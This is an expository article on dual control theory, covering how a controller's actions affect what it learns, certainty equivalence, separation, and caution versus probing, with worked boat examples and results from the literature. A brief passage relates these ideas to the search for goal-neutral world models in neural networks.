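# The dual effect of control: why gathering information ties an agent's estimates to its goals

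## Background: estimating a system while controlling it

In control theory, an action has a *dual effect* when it changes both a system and how accurately the controller will later know that system. A driver who brakes on a wet road slows the car and also finds out how slippery the road is. The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum described the resulting problem in 1960 and called it dual control. It can arise wherever a controller must act on incomplete measurements. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia et al., 2026) lists navigation with intermittent sensor readings, robots exploring with limited feedback, and epidemic control, where health authorities have to infer infections from sparse testing. In such cases an agent's knowledge depends partly on its goals, because its goals influence its actions, which affect what it measures.

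The example of a physician treating a patient, from *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025), introduces the main terms. The *state* is the patient's true condition, meaning the facts that affect what happens next, some of them hidden. *Observations*, such as symptoms and X-ray images, depend on the state but show it imperfectly. The physician's *actions* are treatments and tests. The *objective* is to keep a total cost low, such as harm from the illness plus harm from unnecessary treatment. The *belief* is the probability distribution over possible conditions given all observations and actions so far, for example 70 percent pneumonia and 30 percent something milder. The *cost-to-go* is the expected cost from now to the end if the physician chooses well. Two patients with the same cough can have very different costs-to-go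 if one of them has a tumour.

A system's state should include the variables needed to predict what the system will do next. For a robot arm, these include velocity as well as position, since the arm's next position depends on both. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a motor's temperature also belongs in the state if it limits the force the motor can deliver.

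The general method for choosing actions in such problems is dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. At each stage, the best action minimises the immediate loss plus the expected future loss from the belief that will result. Learning affects the second term because some actions lead to a more precise belief than others, and a more precise belief may reduce the loss from later decisions.

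### A case where actions do not affect knowledge

This complication disappears when the dynamics are linear (the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise), the cost is quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian. Engineers call this well-known case the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG.

The smallest version has a single number as its state. Picture a boat on a line, with x its distance from a buoy and u the push from its engine:

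x′ = x + u + w

Here x′ is the next position and w is random drift with variance 1. After each step, a sensor gives the reading y = x′ + v, where v is measurement noise, also with variance 1. Suppose the controller's belief about x is Gaussian with mean m and variance P, where P starts at 1.

The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, updates this belief in two moves. It first predicts. The controller knows its own push, so the mean shifts to m + u, and the drift raises the variance to P + 1. It then corrects the prediction with the observation:

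m′ = m + u + K(y − m − u), with K = (P + 1)/(P + 2)

The gain K is the weight on the gap between the reading and the prediction. The variance left after the observation, the *posterior variance*, is

P′ = (P + 1)/(P + 2)

The variance starts at 1, rises to 2 in the prediction, and falls to 0.667 after the observation. In the second round it rises to 1.667 and falls to 0.625, and the third round ends at 0.619. The variance after each observation settles at 0.618, where each observation removes as much variance as the drift adds.

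The push u does not appear in that sequence because it cancels out of the prediction error: (x + u + w) − (m + u) = x − m + w. The push moves the boat and the estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, works through the same numbers for a push of 0 and a push of 2, and gets a predicted variance of 2 and a gain of 2/3 both times. An engineer could therefore calculate every variance before the boat left harbour, without knowing its destination.

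Let each step have cost ½(x² + ru²), where r weights the control effort u. If the controller could see x exactly, dynamic programming would give a cost-to-go of ½px², plus a constant due to the drift, and the controller would push x back by the fraction p/(r + p) of its displacement. Lee derives the backward recursion for p, which here is p = 1 + rp⁺/(r + p⁺), where p⁺ is the value one step later. When r is 1 and many steps remain, p approaches 1.618 and the fraction approaches 0.618. Raising r to 10 penalizes effort more heavily and lowers the fraction to about 0.27.

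But the controller does not see x. The best it can do is apply the same fraction to its estimate m, as the scalar case shows. Averaged over the belief, the future cost ½p(x + u + w)² equals ½p[(m + u)² + P + 1]. The uncertainty raises the expected cost through the terms P + 1, which do not depend on u, so the best push is the one that would be best if x equalled m. The same holds at earlier steps because no push can alter the later variances either. Lee proves the general result by splitting the expected cost into a part that no control can change and a squared gap between the actual control and the one that would be best with full knowledge.

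*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) calls results of this kind far from obvious, and faults early treatments for overlooking a subtlety about Gaussian noise. If a controller responds nonlinearly to its observations, the boat's position across repeated voyages may not follow a Gaussian distribution. In the scalar example, the belief on any one voyage is still Gaussian because the record of that voyage includes the pushes.

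### Certainty equivalence, separation and the dual effect

*Certainty equivalence* means acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. The boat's controller does this when it applies its fraction to m. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, credit Simon and Theil with the idea and show that the usual description, "replace the uncertain quantity by its mean", is ambiguous. For example, a growth factor that is equally likely to be 1 or 9 has a mean of 5. But if the same factor is written as the square of a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 3, that number's mean is 2, which gives a factor of 4. They resolve the ambiguity by working out the best action for each possible truth and then averaging the actions. For the boat, this gives the same action as using the mean of x, because the best action is proportional to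 x.

*Separation* means designing the estimator without using the objective, and the controller without considering how the estimates are made. In the boat example, raising the penalty on effort from 1 to 10 reduces the control fraction from 0.618 to 0.27 but doesn't change any of the variances. A worse sensor increases the variances without affecting the control fraction.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse formally defined the dual effect in a 1974 paper. As Derpich and Yüksel (2022) restate the definition in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, the control has no dual effect of second order when the covariance (the many-dimensional counterpart of variance) of the estimation error, given the record so far, is the same whatever the past actions were. The boat example meets this condition. There are matching definitions for higher moments.

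A small change makes it fail. Let the engine have an unknown strength b, so that

x′ = x + bu + w

To keep the arithmetic short, let the controller now see x exactly, which leaves b as the only hidden quantity. Each step then supplies one measurement of b, because x′ − x = bu + w. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study exactly this kind of measurement. If the belief about b has variance P before the push, its variance afterwards is

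P′ = P/(1 + Pu²)

This time the variance depends on the push u. With P = 1, a push of 1 halves the variance and a push of 3 cuts it to 0.1. A push of 0 leaves it at 1, because we learn nothing about the engine's strength if it never runs.

The objective now affects how much the controller learns, even if nobody intended it to. Two boats start 3 units from the buoy. Both controllers begin with the same belief about b, with mean 1 and variance 1, and both act as if b were exactly 1. They differ only in r, the penalty on effort. The controller with r = 1 pushes with strength 1.85 and ends the step with a variance of 0.23. The one with r = 10 pushes with strength 0.81 and ends with a variance of 0.60. Neither pushes in order to learn, but the first gets the better estimate because its lower penalty on effort makes it push harder.

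### What "separate" can mean

Writers on this subject disagree, at least on the surface, about how often separation holds. Bayer and colleagues describe LQG as a narrow regime outside which it may fail. Kreidl reports that the separation principle applies to a very general class of problems, including ones where actions change the quality of the measurements. Both are right, because they are using the word for different claims, and at least three are in circulation:

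- the belief is enough to choose the action;
- the estimator can be designed, and its precision predicted, without the objective;
- the controller may ignore its own uncertainty.

All of them are true in LQG, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. Kreidl's example of a machine that may have developed a fault shows that they are different. In each period a sensor gives an imperfect reading of the machine's condition. The owner can let the machine run, repair it, or order a diagnostic test that makes the next reading more reliable. Ordering the test changes what the owner will know, so the problem has a dual effect.

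In a made-up example, the ordinary sensor raises an alarm for 80 percent of faulty machines and 20 percent of sound ones. With the test, it does so for 95 percent of faulty machines and 5 percent of sound ones. Running a faulty machine through the last period costs 100, and a repair costs 70. Before the final reading, the owner puts the probability of a fault at 0.3. An ordinary alarm raises this to 0.63, and an alarm backed by the test raises it to 0.89. Repair has the lower expected cost when the probability exceeds 70/100, so the owner repairs the machine after an alarm backed by the test but not after an ordinary one.

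Once the owner has the belief of 0.89, the log of earlier readings adds nothing to the decision, even under a dual effect. The state by definition covers everything that matters for the future, so a belief about the state, together with a candidate action, determines the probability of every later reading, including readings that a test would make more precise. This holds only if a single decision-maker remembers all past observations and actions. Kreidl uses "separation" to mean that the belief is enough for choosing an action.

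Predicting the estimator's precision, however, requires knowing the objective. For this owner the test is worth buying at any price up to about 6, since it lowers the expected cost of the last period from 30 to 23.9. (That difference is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the objective from learning something before acting.) Suppose a second owner has an identical machine whose repairs cost 1 instead of 70. This owner will repair after any reading, because even a clean test result would leave a 2 percent chance of a fault costing 100, an expected cost of 2. The test is therefore worth nothing to the second owner, who will not buy it and will go into the last period knowing less. How accurate each owner's belief will be thus depends on their costs, whereas the boat's variances can be computed in advance.

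Ignoring uncertainty can also be a mistake. After an ordinary alarm a fault is more likely than not, so an owner who treats the best guess as the truth pays 70 for a repair, even though letting the machine run has an expected cost of only 63. The same owner would never order a test, believing there was nothing left to find out. The damage varies from problem to problem. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) examines systems whose inputs affect what the controller observes, and finds cases where the standard LQG controller is optimal, cases where it is suboptimal, and cases where it is a local maximum. So a dual effect does not guarantee that certainty equivalence fails, and the exact conditions took decades to work out.

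Throughout all this, the rule for updating a belief stays free of the objective. For a problem with finitely many states, Bayes' rule reads

new belief in x′ ∝ P(y | x′, u) × Σₓ P(x′ | x, u) × old belief in x

The sum predicts the system's state after action u, and the factor in front weights each possible state by how likely it makes the observation y. Every term describes the machine or the sensor. If someone gave the second owner a tested alarm for free, that owner would also arrive at 0.89. Likewise, if the two boats had made the same push and moved the same distance, their estimates of b would be identical, whatever their fuel cost.

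The objective affects which data the agent receives and how much a given amount of uncertainty matters, and under a dual effect this influence can be large. But Bayes' rule does not use the objective when updating on data the agent already has.

The distinction matters to people who look for goals inside neural networks, many of whom hope to find a model of the world in one place and the goal in another, so that they could read or change one without disturbing the other. Suppose a network learned to steer the first boat, the one with the known engine, optimally. Its estimates would be equally precise no matter how heavily effort was penalized, so it would be reasonable to look for a *goal-neutral world model*, meaning one whose content and accuracy do not depend on the agent's goal. Two networks with different goals steering the boat with the unknown engine could both apply Bayes' rule correctly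 and still differ in how accurately they estimate that engine's behavior, because they ran it differently. A difference in accuracy between them would therefore not show that the goal had affected the updating. Real networks may not follow Bayes' rule, in which case the goal could affect the updating as well.

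## A controller that does not know its own strength

The controllers of the two boats with the unknown engine acted as if the engine's strength were exactly 1, and they learned about it only as a side effect of steering. A better controller would decide how hard to push by also considering that each push measures the engine's strength.

Feldbaum worked on this question in a series of papers from Moscow. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), he posed the problem of designing the statistically best closed-loop system, one that adjusts its actions to what it observes. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described such a controller as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the system to the required state. A boat has only one engine, so the same push has to serve as both a trial action and a directive one.

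In principle, dynamic programming solves the problem, with the controller's belief in place of the state. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the general algorithm. *Theory of dual control* (1961) then applied it to steadying a linear system and searching for the lowest point of a parabola.

For a boat with an unknown engine, the belief consists of an estimate b̂ of the engine's strength and a variance P. With noise of variance Q instead of 1, the earlier formula for the variance after a push u becomes

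P′ = P/(1 + Pu²/Q)

*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) shows that the estimate also moves, by an amount that is random before the push. The variance of that amount is P − P′, the same as the drop in the belief's variance. With P = 0.5, Q = 0.2 and a push of 1.63, the belief's variance will fall to 0.065 and the estimate will typically move by about 0.66. The controller can't know the direction in advance, but it can work out how useful the result is likely to be.

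Computing the best push this way is much harder than describing the method. "In practice, the problem only begins with these equations," wrote Tse (1974) in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*. The cost-to-go generally has no formula, so a computer has to store it as a table over beliefs. This is easy enough for a single unknown gain, for which Wang and colleagues used a grid of 9,801 beliefs and compared 401 actions at each. But Tse tested his methods on a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. A Gaussian belief about these nine quantities has 9 means and 45 variances and covariances, so a table with ten values for each would need 10⁵⁴ entries. Klenske and Hennig (2016), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem is also a form of Bayesian reinforcement learning and call its exact solution intractable.

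### Two steps with an unknown engine

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, made the problem small enough to find the optimum by simulation. Their system has one state x, which starts at 0, and runs for two steps:

x′ = ax + bu + c + v

The controller sees x exactly and knows a and c, but it doesn't know the gain b. The noise v has variance Q. The controller has to keep the expected value of this cost low:

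½(x₁² + x₂² + ru₀² + ru₁²)

In the boat example, a current carries the boat c units away from the buoy in each step, and the engine has to bring it back. In the first case, c is 3.5, a is 0.7, and the belief about b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5. A unit of thrust should therefore bring the boat back by half a unit, but the variance is large enough that there is about a 24 percent chance that b is positive, in which case thrust will drive the boat further away.

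Dynamic programming starts with the last push. Let d = ax₁ + c be the place where the boat would end up, on average, with its engine off, and let b̂ and P describe the belief after the first step. The expected squared distance from the buoy after a push u is

(d + b̂u)² + Pu² + Q

The middle term is there because a harder push magnifies any error about the engine. It makes the best push smaller:

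u₁ = −b̂d/(r + b̂² + P)

Certainty equivalence leaves out P. With an estimate of −0.5, a variance P of 0.5 and r = 0.2, it gives a push of 1.11d, while the full formula gives 0.53d. In *Caution and probing in stochastic control* (1972), Jacobs and Patchell called terms like P *caution* and terms that account for the value of learning *probing*. The last push involves no probing, since no later decision could use the result.

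Substituting this push into the cost gives the expected cost of the last step:

½d² × (r + P)/(r + b̂² + P) + ½Q

This shows the value of knowing the engine better. For an estimate of −0.5, as before, and r = 0.2, the fraction falls from 0.74 when P is 0.5 to 0.44 when P is 0. With r = 1, it falls only from 0.86 to 0.80. Removing the same uncertainty therefore reduces the fraction about five times as much when the penalty on effort is low. (This comparison holds the estimate fixed, though in reality the estimate would change as the variance fell.) A controller with a high penalty on effort will hardly run the engine, so it has little use for an accurate figure of the engine's strength. The knowledge has no value if the boat will drift to the buoy anyway, because d is then 0.

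The first push is more complicated because it changes both x₁ and the belief that the second push will rely on. Bar-Shalom and Tse approximate its cost as follows. For each candidate push, they lay out the path that the system would follow if there were no noise and the current estimates were correct. They then calculate the cost of small departures from that path. The total is a sum of three terms:

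- The deterministic term is the cost of the path itself.
- The caution term covers the uncertainty that will be present before the next observation, plus later noise. The controller can't remove this uncertainty, but its push affects how much the uncertainty costs.
- The probing term is the uncertainty that will remain after the next observation, multiplied by a weight.

The weight in the probing term is calculated from the cost function and the dynamics, working backwards from the final step. It has been described as approximately the value of future information. The original objective doesn't reward learning, and the probing term appears only because a better estimate means the second push requires less effort or is more effective. A similar term arises without being added by hand in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), where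 a controller has to track the best operating point while its location is unknown. The expected squared tracking error splits into one part for getting close to the predicted best point and another for the uncertainty about where that point is.

In Case I, where r is 1, the deterministic term is lowest at a push of 2.53, the certainty-equivalent choice. As the push grows, the caution term rises and the probing term falls. The caution term is much steeper, so the sum of all three terms is lowest at a push of 1.33, which approximates the true optimum. A search for the true optimum, using 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate push, found the lowest average cost at a push of 1.63.

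They did this for seven cases. The table gives the first push and then the average cost for three controllers. The middle one, which they call open-loop optimal feedback, is cautious because it allows for its uncertainty about b, but it never probes because it plans as if it would never learn anything more.

| Case | Setting | Certainty equivalence | Cautious, no probing | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
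| I | r = 1 | 2.53 / 18.16 | 1.71 / 17.24 | 1.63 / 17.23 |
| II | r = 0.2 | 5.30 / 17.18 | 2.69 / 12.53 | 2.46 / 12.50 |
| III | as II, with Q = 1 | 5.30 / 18.47 | 2.69 / 14.55 | 2.85 / 14.54 |
| IV | as II, with prior mean of b = 0 | 0 / 24.10 | 0 / 24.10 | 1.67 / 17.60 |
| V | as II, with c = 1 and Q = 0.5 | 1.51 / 2.114 | 0.77 / 1.889 | 0.89 / 1.881 |
| VI | as V, with a = 0.25 | 1.25 / 1.563 | 0.62 / 1.414 | 0.70 / 1.411 |
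| VII | as VI, with Q = 0.2 and no cost on x₁ | 0.34 / 0.656 | 0.49 / 0.633 | 0.85 / 0.605 |

Case IV is the clearest example of probing. The engine may be strong, but the controller has no information about which way it pushes, so its best estimate of b is 0. A certainty-equivalent controller treats that estimate as exact and leaves the engine off. The cautious controller also leaves it off, because thrust in an unknown direction uses effort and adds risk. Neither controller learns anything from the first step, so both leave the engine off again. Two more elaborate methods, by the economists Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, also choose 0, even though they were meant to account for future learning.

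The optimal first push is 1.67, and it serves only to gather information about b. A push of −1.67 would be equally good because the problem is symmetrical. According to a calculation from the settings of Case IV, the push raises the expected cost of the first step by about 1, from 6.2 to 7.2, because it takes effort and adds risk. It also reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to 0.063, so the controller can usually push in the right direction next time. This lowers the expected cost of the second step by about 7.5, from 17.9 to 10.4.

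### How the objective changes what the controller learns

Cases I and II have the same boat, current, noise and initial belief. They differ only in r, the penalty on effort, which is 1 in Case I and 0.2 in Case II. The lower penalty raises the optimal first push from 1.63 to 2.46. Bar-Shalom and Tse don't report the resulting variances of b, but they can be calculated from the pushes in the table and the formula for P′. In one step, the variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.065 in Case I and to about half that, 0.031, in Case II.

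The middle column of the table suggests that this difference is not evidence of more probing by the second controller. The cautious controller never probes, yet the same calculation gives it variances of 0.060 and 0.026, which are just as far apart. Its better estimate in Case II is a by-product of the lower penalty on steering, as it was for the two boats. In both cases the optimal push is a little smaller than the cautious one, probably because a controller that expects to know its engine better next time can leave more of the correction until then, and here that outweighs the incentive to push harder to learn.

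Certainty equivalence leads to the most accurate estimates. In Case II, its push of 5.30 reduces the variance to 0.007. But its average cost is 17.18, against an optimum of 12.50, because it pushes hard with an engine whose strength is very uncertain. So the accuracy of a controller's estimates is a poor guide to how much weight its design gives to information.

Tse calls learning "accidental" when it results from actions chosen for other reasons, and "deliberate" when it results from probing. In his simulations, the objective affected both. He ran the system with six unknown parameters for 20 steps under two objectives, using the same initial beliefs and noise samples for each. The first objective required one of the three state variables to end near 20. The second, which is harder, also required the other two to end near 0.

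Under certainty equivalence, the controller used about the same control energy for both objectives until around step 12. After that, the harder objective required larger actions, which produced much better estimates of the gains. The average cost was 104 for the harder objective and 114 for the easier one. Tse attributes this odd result to the extra accidental learning. With only 20 runs and standard deviations above 100, the difference in cost could be due to chance, but his plots of the estimation errors clearly show the difference in learning.

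Tse's dual controller, an earlier version of the approximation described above, behaved differently from the start. It used more energy in the early steps for the harder objective because it would need accurate estimates at the end. Its total energy before the final step was 12 for the harder objective and 3.2 for the easier one. Its average costs were 28 and 14, much closer to the 15 and 6 of a controller that knew all the parameters.

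A change of target can have a similar effect. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, simulated a ten-step problem in which the cost depended almost entirely on how close the state was to a target at the last step. With a target of 0, his dual controller had an average cost of 10.5, compared with 9.7 for a cautious controller that did not probe, so planning to learn brought no benefit. With a target of 1,000, the dual controller averaged 5,963 and the cautious one 83,697. Reaching a distant target takes a large final push, so a small error in the estimated gain causes a large miss.

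### How often probing is worth the trouble

In most of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, probing hardly matters. The cautious controller comes within half a percent of the optimal cost in all but Cases IV and VII. Certainty equivalence gives costs 5 to 37 percent above the optimum. In Case II, for example, caution alone reduces the excess from 37 percent to 0.3 percent.

Bar-Shalom and Tse give two explanations. With only two steps, the controller has little time to use what it learns from the first. And except in Case IV, it has to push anyway, so it learns about b by accident. They conclude that caution dominates probing in every case except Case IV. Their table gives some reason to doubt this for Case VII, where the objective ignores the boat's position after the first step, so an early experiment carries little penalty. The optimal push there is 0.85, two and a half times the certainty-equivalent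 push, and the cautious controller does almost 5 percent worse than the optimum.

Their approximate dual controller was often a poor substitute for the optimal one. It did well in Case IV, where it pushed with strength 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70. In each of the other six cases, its average cost was higher than the cautious controller's, and in Case VII it was also higher than that of certainty equivalence. They call for comparisons on longer and more realistic problems, and report that computing time was the main obstacle.

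Norman found that probing can go badly wrong when a controller underestimates its gain. In one run of an experiment where the true gain was 1, the first few observations produced an estimate of 0.157. From this estimate, the dual controller calculated that it could probe with a large action at little loss. It applied an action of −8.1, which moved the state to −8.4, and had to use the next step to correct this. The loss for the run was 47.7, against 12.4 for the cautious controller. Over 300 runs of this problem, the cautious controller's average loss was 15.9 and the dual controller's was 20.5. Norman concludes that active learning can do worse than passive learning when errors in the estimates exaggerate the value of probing. This is a problem for dual control in general, because a controller has the most reason to probe when it knows least about what its probing will do.

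Wang and colleagues studied when probing is worthwhile by computing an almost exact solution to a simple problem with one unknown parameter. In this problem, the best action for the current step alone equals the current estimate of the parameter. The optimal action differs noticeably from that estimate only when the estimate is small and its variance is large. A small estimate calls for a small action, which reveals little, so the optimal controller takes a larger one. Probing adds little when the estimate is large, because ordinary control already provides enough information, or when the variance is small, because there is little left to learn. The calculation replaces the Gaussian noise with a coin flip of the same mean and variance, and Wang and colleagues have yet to work out how much difference this makes.

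Caution is most harmful in the same region. Ritschel's lecture notes in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) describe a "turn-off" phenomenon that can occur when the gain drifts over time. High uncertainty about the gain leads a cautious controller to act weakly. Weak actions provide little information, so the uncertainty grows and the next action is weaker still. Case IV is an extreme version, in which the controller never starts. Ritschel lists as remedies a minimum action size and a small test signal added to the ordinary control. Both are much easier to compute than the optimum. But an engineer has to choose the size of the minimum or the test signal, whereas dynamic programming would derive the amount of probing from the objective.

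### Preparing for the worst engine

All the controllers so far start from a probability distribution over the engine's strength. In the lecture slides *Dual Control*, Rantzer criticises this approach because the dynamic programming is prohibitively complex and the results are not robust to wrong assumptions about the system's structure. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) designs the controller for the worst case instead and derives an explicit control law.

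In Rantzer's problem, the state x is a vector and the next state is Ax + Bu plus a disturbance. The controller knows the matrix A but not B, the vector of gains. It knows only that B lies in a certain set, which also contains the negative of every vector in it. At the start, it therefore can't tell whether a push will help or do harm. Rantzer focuses on B because a controller can learn about A by watching, but can learn about B only by acting. His control law guarantees that the expected total cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance for every B in the set.

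At each step, the controller looks for the push that does best against the least favourable B. It scores each candidate B by how poorly it would perform if that B were true, minus a penalty for fitting the past data badly. With enough data, a single candidate is the worst, and the controller acts as if that candidate were true. Rantzer calls this stage certainty equivalence. With too little data, the worst case is a blend of two candidates with opposite signs. A steady push in either direction could then be wrong, so the controller chooses its push at random, which produces information without committing to a direction.

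The law also specifies when to experiment. In Rantzer's example, with two state variables, the mean square of the push must be at least about

(|Ax|² − 0.89|x|²)/4

In one direction, this system's state halves at every step without control. |Ax|² is then 0.25|x|², so the formula gives a negative number and the controller doesn't need to push. In another direction, the state grows by 10 percent per step, so |Ax|² is 1.21|x|² and the controller has to act. Rantzer's simulation starts close to the first direction. The controller stays idle for three steps because exploring isn't yet worthwhile, and it learns nothing about B. It then makes a single randomised push and quickly learns the gains.

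The number 0.89 depends on how heavily the objective weights the state. Doubling that weight would lower the number to 0.79, and the controller would start experimenting at some states where it now does nothing. As in the two-step example, the objective affects when informative data arrive.

In Rantzer's controller, however, the objective also influences the estimate it draws from given data. It acts on the value of B with the highest score, and that score includes the cost. During the three idle steps, as Rantzer notes, its value of B comes purely from the worst-case calculation. Two such controllers with identical records but different objectives could therefore act on different values of B, which can't happen with Bayesian controllers that start from the same belief.

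## When estimation and control can be designed apart

Planning to learn takes a lot of computation, and in most of the two-step cases above it gained very little. Engineers would like to know in advance when it can gain nothing, because then one team could build the estimator and another the controller. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, gave the classic answer for a class of problems wider than LQG.

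In this class the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, with some penalty on every action. The noise in the dynamics has zero mean and is uncorrelated from one step to the next, but it doesn't have to be Gaussian. The sensor's reading may be any function of the state and some independent noise, so a sensor that reports only which side of the buoy the boat is on would qualify.

The earlier second-order condition requires that past actions not affect the variance. More generally, a control has *no dual effect of order r* if past actions do not affect the average r-th power of the gap between the state and its estimate. Order 3, for example, concerns how lopsided the belief is. With a quadratic cost, only order 2 matters. As Derpich and Yüksel restate the theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second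 order.

### Why no dual effect is enough

Take the boat with the known engine again, but give it an arbitrary sensor. As in Lee's proof for LQG, the controller has to minimise the squared gap between its push and the best push with full knowledge, which is −Lx, where L is the control fraction p/(r + p). The controller knows only its estimate m, so the average squared gap has two parts:

average of (u + Lx)² = average of (u + Lm)² + L² × average of P

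The first term on the right measures how far the push departs from certainty equivalence, which would set u to −Lm. The second comes from not knowing x exactly. Each step adds both terms to the total cost, weighted by ½(r + p). If no push can change the variance P, the second term is fixed, and the controller does best by making the first term zero, which is certainty equivalence. This argument works for any noise distribution and any sensor.

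If pushes can change P, departing from certainty equivalence may lower the total cost. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) gives an example with a crude sensor. The state starts at 2, which the controller knows, and then moves by the first push plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. The sensor reports only whether the new position is below −1.6, above 1.6 or in between. The controller then makes one more push, and nearly all of the cost depends on where the state ends up.

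Certainty equivalence gives a first push of −1.33, which brings the state to 0.67 on average. The sensor then reports the middle band about 91 percent of the time, so its report carries little information. Rabi and colleagues show that the optimal push is different. A calculation using their settings and Gaussian noise puts it at about −0.51. This leaves the state near 1.49, close to one of the sensor's thresholds, where two reports are almost equally likely. The expected variance after the report drops from 0.33 to 0.18. Departing from certainty equivalence adds 0.02 to the expected loss, while the better estimate reduces it by 0.145.

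### The converse fails

The theorem also includes the converse, that if certainty equivalence is optimal for all cost weights, there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the converse.

Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal only if either the push has no influence on the cost of later uncertainty or the certainty-equivalent push also minimises that cost. They ruled out the second possibility because the certainty-equivalent push changes with the penalty on effort, while the cost of later uncertainty does not. That reason does not hold when the estimate is exactly 0, because the certainty-equivalent push is then 0 under every penalty.

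Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses this gap. The state starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and each step adds noise of variance 1. The first reading is blank, and the second gives only the sign of the state. The estimate is 0 before the first push, so a certainty-equivalent controller leaves the engine off.

The push affects how accurately the controller can estimate the state. If the current state and the push both enter the next state with a coefficient of 1, a push of 0 gives the next state a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the sign reading cuts the expected variance to 0.73. After a push of 2, the next state is very probably positive, so the sign is less informative and the expected variance is 1.41. The sign reading is most useful when both signs are equally likely, which happens after a push of 0. A push of 0 therefore minimises both terms of the cost, whatever their weights,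 so certainty equivalence is optimal even though the control has a dual effect.

This refutes the "only if", but the counterexample depends on the starting mean. If the mean were 1, the most informative push would be −1, which would centre the state on the sensor's threshold. The certainty-equivalent push would be −L, which is weaker because L is less than 1. The optimum would lie between the two, so certainty equivalence would fail. It holds in the counterexample because the sensor is most informative at the state the objective favours, whereas in Rabi and colleagues' example the two differ.

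Derpich and Yüksel also object that the 1974 condition is too strict, because it requires estimates to be equally accurate after every possible sequence of actions, including ones that no sensible controller would take. They illustrate this with a position sensor that is exact near the target and noisy farther away.

Suppose the boat's sensor is exact within 2.62 units of the buoy. The boat starts within 1 unit of the buoy, and drift moves it by at most 1 unit per step. A controller that removes a fraction 0.618 of the displacement at each step keeps the boat within the exact range. A push of 7 would send the boat out of range and spoil the next reading, so the control has a dual effect by the 1974 definition. Certainty equivalence is still optimal, because a controller whose sensor was exact everywhere would steer the same way, and a controller with less information can't do better than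 that one.

Their weaker condition requires the average squared estimation error to be the same only across a limited set of policies, which must include an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. This is enough to make the certainty-equivalent policy optimal. The cost formula includes a penalty for departing from that policy, so another policy could achieve a lower cost only by producing better estimates, which the condition rules out.

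Taken literally, the condition also holds whenever certainty equivalence is optimal, because the set can then contain only the certainty-equivalent policy. The condition is useful when an engineer can check a larger set without first solving the whole problem, as with the boat that stays in range.

### Designing the sensor to restore separation

Sometimes an engineer can remove the incentive to probe. In Rabi and colleagues' example, the thresholds are fixed at −1.6 and 1.6, so the controller has to move the state to where the sensor is informative. If the sensor can instead move its thresholds, it can compute each push from the control policy and its own past reports, subtract the push's effect, and report on what remains. Rabi and colleagues call this a *controls-forgetting* encoder. With the best three-way division of Gaussian noise, the expected variance after the report is about 0.09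 whatever the push, so probing gains nothing and the controller can use the certainty-equivalent push of −1.33.

They prove that when an engineer can choose both the encoder and the controller freely at every step, there is always an optimal design in which the controller uses certainty equivalence and the encoder minimises a weighted sum of squared estimation errors. The weights come from the control objective, so the objective still affects which errors count most in the encoder's design. If the encoder's thresholds or the controller's pushes must come from a restricted set, this design may no longer be optimal.

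Whether estimation and control can be separated also depends on memory. According to *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems*, a textbook chapter, linear systems with linear observations have no dual effect for actions fixed in advance, provided that later decisions can draw on all earlier observations. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, nonlinear control beats the best linear control despite linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. This is a different kind of failure because it involves two controllers with different information, and the first controller's action can serve as a signal to the second. The dual effect discussed here arises even for a single controller that remembers everything.

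### When better knowledge is worth nothing

The sign sensor showed that certainty equivalence can survive a dual effect when the most informative action is also the certainty-equivalent one. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson found a less accidental way for this to happen. They study the measurement

y = θu + e

where θ is unknown, u is the action and e is noise with variance 1. This is the problem of the unknown engine reduced to its essentials. The belief about θ has mean m and variance P, and as before an action u reduces the variance to P/(1 + Pu²), so the 1974 condition fails for every belief.

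In the main example, the agent wants its action u to match θ and incurs a penalty of (u − θ)². The best action for the current step alone is u = m. This may no longer be the best action when the agent also considers the cost-to-go J(m, P), which depends on its next belief.

An action that lowers the variance by a small amount η affects the expected cost-to-go in two ways. The lower variance changes it by −η × ∂J/∂P. The estimate also moves at random, with variance η, which changes the average by ½η × ∂²J/∂m². (If J curves upwards in m, random movement raises its average.) The two changes cancel when

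∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, with P in place of time. If it holds for every belief, the changes also cancel for large reductions in variance, because a large reduction is a series of small ones. The expected cost-to-go is then the same after every action, so the agent can consider only the current step, and certainty equivalence is optimal.

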